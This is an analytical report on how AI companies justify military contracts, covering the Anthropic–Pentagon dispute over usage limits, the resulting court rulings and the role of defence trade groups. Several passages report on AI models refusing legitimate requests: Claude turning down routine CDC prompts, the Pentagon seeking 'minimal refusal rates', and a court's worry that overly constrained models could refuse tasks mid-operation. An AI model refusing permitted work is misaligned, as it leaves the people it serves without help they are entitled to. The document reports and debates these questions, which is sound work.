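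Anthropic's language hardened between July 2025, when it said it wanted democracies to keep their technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse", and February 2026, when Amodei said he wanted to defeat adversaries. But Amodei was then refusing a Pentagon demand and had good reason to show that he was not refusing out of dislike for the military, so the harder tone may reflect that dispute more than a change of view.

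Some of the firms' wording is similar enough to suggest imitation. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI, "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Four months later Google wrote that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". This looks like what DiMaggio and Powell called mimetic pressure. Both companies could also have been drawing on the language of the White House, since OpenAI was responding to a White House memorandum.

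### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons. Neither has had to explain a change of position on military work. GRIP (2026), a peace research institute in Brussels, observes that security work is part of both companies' identity and that they joined Project Maven without the internal revolt that Google faced. In their manifestos, the two companies criticise the officials who run Pentagon purchasing and the rest of Silicon Valley.

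The best-known public argument is *The Defense Reformation*, a 4,000-word essay that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, published in October 2024. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sankar began with a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon, after which a senior official warned defence contractors to expect drastic cuts. Dozens of firms merged into a few, and in Sankar's account commercial technology and defence then separated in a "Great Schism". Sankar wrote that, with China advancing, the United States was in an undeclared state of emergency and the Pentagon had to buy faster and with fewer rules. In a 7,000-word manifesto, Anduril urged the Pentagon to buy technology the way industry does to "reboot the arsenal of democracy", borrowing the phrase "arsenal of democracy" that Franklin Roosevelt made famous in 1940.

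In a 2025 book, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, complained that a generation of technology founders had talked about lofty purposes and then built "photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces". By then Palantir was running Claude, which also powers a well-known chat interface, for its customers on classified networks.

Both groups of companies invoke China, democracy and deterrence. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, has argued, much as OpenAI did, that investment in defence technology helps to "deter unnecessary wars". Sankar and Anduril wanted the state to rewrite its purchasing rules, while the general-purpose firms mostly wanted people to accept a new line of business. The general-purpose firms also talked far more about limits and safeguards, probably because they had consumers and researchers who might leave.

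The evidence that the two groups worked together is stronger than the evidence that one borrowed from the other. Anthropic confirmed a partnership with Palantir within days of Meta naming Palantir and Anduril as Llama partners, and OpenAI announced one with Anduril at the end of the year (Business Report, 2026). The nearest thing to evidence of borrowing is the Andreessen Horowitz essay that one of Hays's investors credited with changing executives' minds. The deterrence argument is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was using it before its partnership with Anduril and Cold War strategists had used it long before either company existed. "Warfighter" is the Pentagon's own word, and Andreessen Horowitz, xAI and Amodei have all used it.

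### What studies of the language have found

Research on these statements is mostly qualitative. *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* examines virtual demonstrations by Palantir and Anduril, and concludes that they present algorithmic warfare as clean, controllable and precise, without showing what its victims go through. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, 2025) examines how such companies claim to know what future wars will be like. It opens with an April 2025 talk in which Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, asked the audience to imagine a surprise Chinese attack on Taiwan. Findings from two defence companies may not apply to OpenAI or Google, whose announcements tend to focus on paperwork and cyber defence.

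*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of testimony from the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. One recurring theme was "AI nationalism", the suggestion that AI upholds the nation's ideals and its position against rivals. At one hearing Rijul Gupta, who ran the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators not to adopt regulations like China's. The first hearings came before any of the five firms had loosened its rules on military work, so witnesses were already using the China argument against regulation when the firms applied it to defence.

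Kwak's team built software that detects frames and ran it on 1.5 million New York Times articles from 2000 to 2017. Short-term swings in the frames closely followed major events. Schwinges and Lock's *Constructing corporate media legitimacy through the public interest* analysed statements by large technology companies in the news to see how appeals to the public interest build pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Neither study is about military AI. None of this research counted how often the five firms used each frame when they talked about military work, so any ranking of the frames depends on the reader's judgement.

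*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) surveyed companies and found that about 65% trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, while under 2% did not. Drawing also on interviews and earlier literature, it concluded that ethical worries mattered less in firms' decisions about taking Pentagon contracts than the cost and difficulty of performing them. Firms willing to answer such a survey may be friendlier to the Pentagon than most. Still, the finding raises the possibility that firms make moral arguments mainly for outsiders and staff, and decide on other grounds.

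### The argument in four premises

The frames fit together into one argument, though the firms usually give only parts of it. Its strongest version has four premises:

1. Rival states will deploy military AI whatever American firms do.
2. Democracies will be worse off if their armed forces fall behind.
3. These firms' models make a real difference to who is ahead.
4. Supplying the models with safeguards does more good than abstaining.

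If all four hold, the firms should supply democratic armed forces.

The premise about rivals is only that they will put AI to military use, as the Chinese military had reportedly done with Llama. The usual objection is that the race is imaginary, but the premise doesn't require a race for dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who say that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, that almost nobody outside the West promotes its stronger forms, and that the real contest is between American companies. A better objection is that American firms speed rivals up by joining in. Hassabis told Axios' *AI+* (2025) that AI gets harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race. The reply is that restraint has to be mutual, and Hassabis also thought that rules work only when most nations agree to them, which was becoming less likely.

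Whether democracies are worse off if they fall behind depends partly on what their governments would do with a lead. Amodei has written that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit on repression. Platformer, a technology newsletter, replied that the Trump administration already uses AI for the kind of domestic monitoring that Anthropic opposes. Automating surveillance removes the same limit on an elected government. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* argues that the firms also treat users outside the United States as acceptable collateral. OpenAI's amended contract, for example, rules out domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".

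The firms can reply that democracies, unlike autocracies, have courts, elections and legislatures that may correct abuses. OpenAI also concedes that AI can concentrate state power in any country, which is why it wants its partnerships to strengthen oversight. The reply is fairly strong as a comparison with China, but much less reassuring for people in third countries whom both sides might watch.

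The claim that these particular models matter conflicts with Hassabis's explanation of Google's change, that there are now "tons of models" and much of the technology is "commoditized". If so, the Pentagon loses little when one firm refuses, and Maven did continue without Google. A firm can use this to argue that refusing is pointless, but then it has trouble arguing that its help is vital.

One reply is that officials did not behave as if Claude were easy to replace. According to Amodei, they threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. The other reply is that the firms matter jointly even if none of them matters alone, which also makes a joint refusal more powerful. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred at OpenAI signed an open letter in 2026 asking their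 leaders to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, but both companies signed agreements of their own.

The first three premises, if true, would justify supplying AI on almost any terms, so the case for these firms' approach depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the most detailed defence of them. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps engineers with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI argues that these measures protect better than a usage policy alone, and says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

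Critics doubt that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, and the Pentagon drafted a request for fewer refusals. The firms also have a commercial motive. The AI Now Institute, quoted by Goldman, accused AI companies of using steady public-sector contracts to reduce their financial risk. That motive does not make their premise false, but it is a reason not to let them decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

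OpenAI's latest answer, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, argues that small oversight teams using methods designed for paper records cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and offers to help them catch up. That could work, but overseers who learn about AI from a supplier may also learn the supplier's view of it. Refusing military work has a poor record too, since Google lost the contract through which it might have influenced Maven when it left the programme.

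Someone could accept the whole argument for supplying armed forces and still object to its use in other debates. Its four premises do not imply that the suppliers should face less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how thoroughly AI companies adopted the language of national security when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that would "strengthen American national security", and Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. The paper argues that once a rule on AI becomes a question of national survival, officials stop treating it as a choice with several reasonable answers.

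### Gulf money

Taking investment from Gulf monarchies is hard to reconcile with the argument that democracies must lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. In 2025 he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message, which WIRED had obtained. Amodei wrote that he was not thrilled, but that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

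Amodei sought to keep the Gulf investments "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" so that the investors would gain no leverage. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, he admitted that this safeguard was imperfect because the implicit promise of money in later rounds could cause problems. Publicly, Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*.

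MGX, an Emirati state-owned investment firm, backed OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data centre project in January 2025. Four months later, OpenAI announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which it described as helping foreign governments build their own AI capability "in coordination with the US".

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper warning of an era of "authoritarian AI" led by China, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi already owned a small part of Anthropic. Biddle adds that the United States uses some of the technologies the paper lists as tools of Chinese repression.

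Of the two companies, OpenAI has come closer to acknowledging the problem in a published policy. In its July 2026 principles, it concedes that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says that strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not decide the matter alone, and that human rights and oversight also count. The principles cover governments that use the models, but not those that help to pay for them.

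The firms could argue that a minority stake gives no control, and that Gulf money invested in American laboratories does not go to Chinese ones. This is a reasonable defence of American leadership, and it fits OpenAI's aim for its work with foreign governments, a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". But a country can buy American AI without being a democracy. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* points out that American firms are betting that other countries will see only two possible suppliers, the United States and China.

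Anthropic has sometimes put its principles ahead of revenue. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It turned away Chinese customers but sought investors from the United Arab Emirates, though neither country is a democracy. Washington treats China as an adversary and the UAE as a partner, which explains Anthropic's choices better than how either country is governed.

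## Limits on use and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it put billions of dollars of revenue at risk by its own estimate, far more than it had by turning away Chinese customers. The dispute was over two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

When an AI firm publishes a limit on use, it promises not to help with something a customer may want. The limit can earn moral legitimacy with engineers who would hate to build weapons, since it gives them a reason to stay, and with the public, who may take it as a sign of conscience. But it also makes the product less useful to a military buyer, so the product loses some pragmatic legitimacy. The limit reassures engineers only if it could one day stop the buyer from doing something, which is also why the buyer dislikes it.

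A firm can avoid a dispute over its limits on military use as long as nobody tests them. Anthropic avoided one for about two years, and even advertised its restrictions as a reason for the military to choose Claude.

### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the military was much looser than its public one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had always kept two bans, on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The second covers weapons that choose and attack people without a human deciding.

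According to the California court, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans. Software on the government version scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

The Pentagon did not treat the bans as dangerous at the time. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

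Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it objected mainly to the state of the law. In a statement on 26 February, it pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Scattered records like these reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

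The weapons ban could lapse as models improve, but the surveillance ban would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted this and called Anthropic "no clear-cut hero" because the company was willing to help the Pentagon in the future.

### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two bans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Judge Lin described their exchanges as consistently respectful.

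On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. A memorandum required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The wording lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, so a supplier has no say over legal uses it considers wrong or unsafe.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the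 Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have barred a parts supplier from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

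The formal designation is dated 3 March. Hegseth relied on a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary keep a risky source out of sensitive military systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued. According to the California court, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued an order on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

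Negotiations continued throughout. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. On 9 March Anthropic filed two cases because, according to AEI, a Washington think tank, the two laws put the dispute before different courts.

### OpenAI's agreement and the refusal-rate document

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the uses its contract forbids include both of the uses Anthropic had refused to allow. It backs these bans with its own cloud hosting and filters, security-cleared engineers and a right to end the contract.

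If OpenAI's terms forbid some lawful uses, then the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what Hegseth had called a veto when Anthropic asked for it. If they forbid only what is already illegal, they add little to "any lawful use" except a right to leave when the Pentagon breaks the law. Amodei took the second view. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the messaging "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so this is weak evidence, but the question is fair and only the full contract could settle it. Protesters carried model killer robots to the Capitol on 6 March to oppose the deal.

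OpenAI's safeguards have one advantage over Anthropic's, because a company that hosts its own model and filters has some means of stopping a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic had only a contract clause. This makes the Pentagon's choice of supplier a little odd, since its case against Anthropic relied heavily on the fear that a vendor could interfere with a model during an operation. A vendor that hosts the model in its own cloud seems better able to do that than one that hands over a finished copy.

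The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a model that refuses few requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, labelled P00003, that calls for "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says it rejected this wording in an early draft, but the evidence is mixed. The Intercept's freedom of information request asked only for final contracts, and nothing the publication received was marked as a draft. A paper signed by both sides on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the wording was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. If two versions had the same number, that would explain all of this, and OpenAI's account could be true. Either way, the document shows what the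 Pentagon wanted several weeks before the ultimatum to Anthropic.

The request for fewer refusals could also be innocent, because a chatbot built for the public turns down many questions that are routine for an army. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But refusals are also one way to enforce limits on use, so a model that almost never refuses leaves more of the enforcement to filters and to the engineers monitoring it.

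### The California ruling

Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The case covered Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 law.

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a "redline". He said the Pentagon would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, wanted a role in approving operations and became increasingly hostile in the press.

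Michael later gave two examples. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders indicated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This is the best evidence for the government's worry about a veto, because no one wants to have to call a supplier during a battle. However, the call was part of an offer to relax the limits, and no other attempt by Anthropic to control operations appears in the record. The other example was an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

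The memo's technical argument did not hold up in court. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and that the company might secretly tamper with a future model.

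Judge Lin decided that the real motive was Anthropic's public criticism. The First Amendment protects speech on matters of public concern, including speech that arises from a contract negotiation. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a penalty, the government must prove that it would have imposed the penalty anyway.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the dispute had been about speech. Judge Lin answered that the two bans had been in place for two years without anyone mentioning a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth first raised one after the argument became public. The announcements attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric", "ideology" and "arrogance". She thought the continued talks showed that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic publicly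 and then quietly make a deal.

The California court also found that the government had violated due process. A company is entitled to notice and a chance to reply when the government both damages its reputation with the label "supply-chain risk" and takes away its right to compete for federal work. If the Pentagon had asked, Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding about its access with a letter.

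Judge Lin held that the designation did not fit the 2010 law either. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a sensitive system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped a safeguard in the law. He had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but he mentioned none in his six identical letters to them.

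The government won on some points. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument about the president's constitutional powers and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had only taken interim steps. She also accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The case under the 2018 law, heard by the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. The judges were Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and the same three later decided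 the case.

At the hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They also suggested that the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the label.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It found that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job and that he had not exceeded his powers under the law or the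 Constitution. It also rejected the retaliation claim that had succeeded in California.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This worry differs from the one that failed in California. Anthropic's evidence showed that it could not reach into an installed model, but a model can refuse a task because of its training, without any action by the company. The Pentagon's own tests should catch some of these refusals but might miss others, which could then first appear during an operation.

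Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. The law's history concerned hostile states, and in her view it did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority on similar grounds for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats the law was meant to address.

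| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Is openly insisting on contract limits a supply-chain risk? | No, the law concerns covert sabotage | Yes, the Pentagon had ample support for finding one |
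| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could the Pentagon act without hearing Anthropic first? | No, it showed no urgency | Yes, on urgent national security grounds |

The difference in law explains part of the split, but the scope of the cases probably explains more. Judge Lin was reviewing a ban that covered agencies with no role in defence and companies with no military contract involving Claude, and the government conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. judges only had to decide whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, where deference to the military is easier to defend. The two courts also disagreed about the evidence, reaching opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic's speech was the government's motive.

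The D.C. majority's acceptance of urgency seems harder to defend. The Pentagon had called the product an immediate risk but given itself up to six months to remove it, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in its first motion. The government could answer that pulling software out overnight during a conflict is dangerous too. But that explains only the slow removal, not why Anthropic could not have had a week to reply.

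Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, raises a similar worry about uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

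The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors outside Pentagon work.

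### Who should decide what a military AI model is used for

The courts decided what the two laws allow. They did not settle whether a supplier ought to set such limits, and here both sides have a serious argument. The government's has three premises:

1. Elected officials, and the people they appoint, answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the armed forces fight.
2. A supplier that limits lawful uses takes over part of their decision.
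3. Voters cannot remove a supplier's managers.

The Pentagon and its supporters conclude that the government should not accept limits beyond the law from a supplier it depends on. Hegseth made the point crudely when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes it better. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. case, agrees with Judge Lin that "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a vendor becoming critical to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses. The resulting uncertainty is harmful even if the vendor never uses that control, because a commander has to plan for the possibility.

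Anthropic's best reply is to dispute the second premise. A company that won't sell a product for one purpose doesn't decide what the army does, because the army can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin.

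The reply is strong while there are several good suppliers, but it weakens if one model is far ahead or if all the suppliers adopt the same limits, because a handful of companies would then hold a joint veto over a lawful military activity. In June the government acted on this fear with a presidential memo that barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval.

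The argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but not a reason to tell a contractor's accounts department to stop using Claude.

The case for Anthropic's limits runs as follows:

1. Laws on surveillance and weapons assume that people have to do most of the work, which has kept some lawful activities small.
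2. AI removes this practical limit, so a government can lawfully do things on a scale that legislators never considered.
3. A model's developer has unusually good knowledge of where the model fails.
4. A seller may decline to supply a product for a purpose it thinks wrong, if it is open about this and the buyer can go elsewhere.

These premises imply that a developer may write its own limits into a contract until the law catches up. Data that the government can buy without a warrant illustrates the first two. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, agencies could collect far more than their staff could read.

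The strongest reply is that Congress should decide whether to fill a gap in the law. Legislators may leave a practice legal on purpose, and a company that forbids it by contract overrules them for as long as the government needs its product. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if a supplier with different politics refused to let its model help defend a particular ally. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude is a reason to warn the Pentagon that the model is unreliable, but a general could still decide to take the risk.

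This reply works better for weapons than for surveillance. The armed forces have long experience of judging unreliable equipment, and they suffer much of the harm from a mistake, although civilians suffer some of it too. Surveillance of Americans puts at risk the voters whose consent gives the government its authority, so officials have an interest in leaving the law vague. Dorf argues that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly, and infers from the government's refusal to compromise that Trump and Hegseth want to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That inference goes too far, because an official with no such plans might still refuse the clause, either on principle or because "mass surveillance" is vague enough to cause arguments with the supplier later.

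The two sides agree on quite a lot. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Thayer accepts that a company may walk away. Both arguments would be much weaker if Congress wrote clear rules. They disagree about whether, until then, a lawful use should go ahead unless Congress forbids it, or a supplier may refuse to allow it until Congress has considered it. European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

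### Facing audiences with opposed demands

Deephouse and colleagues advise reassuring enough audiences most of the time, which assumes that reassuring one audience does not alarm another. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the clauses that reassured its staff and the public, so any answer would damage the company's standing with at least one audience.

Anthropic's statements won it public sympathy, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in downloads for the first time, reaching first place on Apple's App Store. But Michael cited the same statements in his memo as evidence that the company was hostile. A quiet refusal might have done less damage to Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon, though employees and customers could not have given the company credit for a refusal they didn't know about.

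Anthropic had wide support in the D.C. case. Groups including Catholic theologians, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed fifteen briefs on its side, while only Thayer's brief supported the government. The count overstates approval of the limits, since several of these groups were defending free speech and the trade associations worried that their members could face similar treatment.

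OpenAI responded to the same pressure differently. It agreed to terms the Pentagon would sign and described its safeguards to everyone else. This kept the Pentagon as a customer, but it meant asking employees and the public to trust a contract they could not read in full. The refusal-rate document then made the contract harder to trust, whatever the signed version contains.

Different parts of the federal government also treated Anthropic differently. After the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and on 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports from around that time, which Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems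 six weeks earlier.

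## Trade groups, lobbying and election spending

Several trade associations backed Anthropic in the D.C. case, although some of their members compete with it. Companies pay trade associations to look after their shared interests, and an association can do some things for an industry that a single company can't.

A trade association can speak for a whole category of supplier. When one company asks Congress for easier purchasing rules, legislators can see that it wants a contract. But the National Venture Capital Association (2024) and two software coalitions, writing about a research programme for small firms, could say that they represented hundreds of start-ups and small businesses. An association can also get its members to agree on common practices, so that a buyer has to learn only one way of testing a model. It also spreads the political risk of an unpopular request. After the Maven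 protests, a company with uneasy engineers had good reason to let an association sign a letter about military contracts.

The benefits of a trade association tend to go to the firms that run it, as happened when cogeneration firms dominated California's independent power association. So it matters which AI firms belong to which group.

### Which firms belong to which group

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI did not. The forum works on the safety of the most capable models, including how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments care about this work for security reasons, but the forum does not help its members sell to armed forces.

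The Silicon Valley Defense Group wants to bring technology companies and the Pentagon together. Its *Annual Report* (2023) described it as a nonprofit foundation connecting "people, capital, and ideas" so that allied democracies keep a technological advantage. It relies on sponsors, and the bank J.P. Morgan is the main sponsor of its yearly ranking of 100 defence start-ups (Silicon Valley Defense Group, 2025). It also organises letters. Its October 2023 announcement, *SVDG Leads Industry Letter to Congress in Support of DIU*, reported that more than 60 companies and investors had asked Congress to strengthen the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology firms. The signatories also backed a House plan to give the unit $1 billion.

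The Software in Defense Coalition (2025) told senators that it represented start-ups, small businesses, "industry thought leaders" and investors, but did not name any of them. In 2023 its chair was Jane Lee, an executive at the defence software start-up Rebellion Defense. The coalition usually signs letters with the National Venture Capital Association and the Alliance for Commercial Technology in Government.

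General technology associations lobby on defence when a bill affects their members. CCIA, which criticised the D.C. ruling against Anthropic, counts Google and Meta among its members. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members have included Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to the armed services committees about the 2027 defence bill in February 2026 through its chief executive, Espinel (2026), and again in August as the House and Senate were reconciling their versions. These groups sometimes oppose requirements that would burden their members. In 2022 the Alliance for Digital Innovation (2022), BSA and others asked the Senate to drop a clause on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a program.

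| Group | Frontier AI firms in it | Defence activity |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | None on military sales |
| Silicon Valley Defense Group | Does not list them in its letter announcement | Its main purpose |
| Software in Defense Coalition | Does not name members in its letters | Its main purpose |
| CCIA | Google, Meta | Occasional, including the Anthropic case |
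| BSA | OpenAI | Letters on the yearly defence bill |

Frontier AI firms seem to have no association set up to present them as military suppliers. The forum most of them belong to avoids the subject, and the two groups that specialise in defence mostly represent start-ups and their investors.

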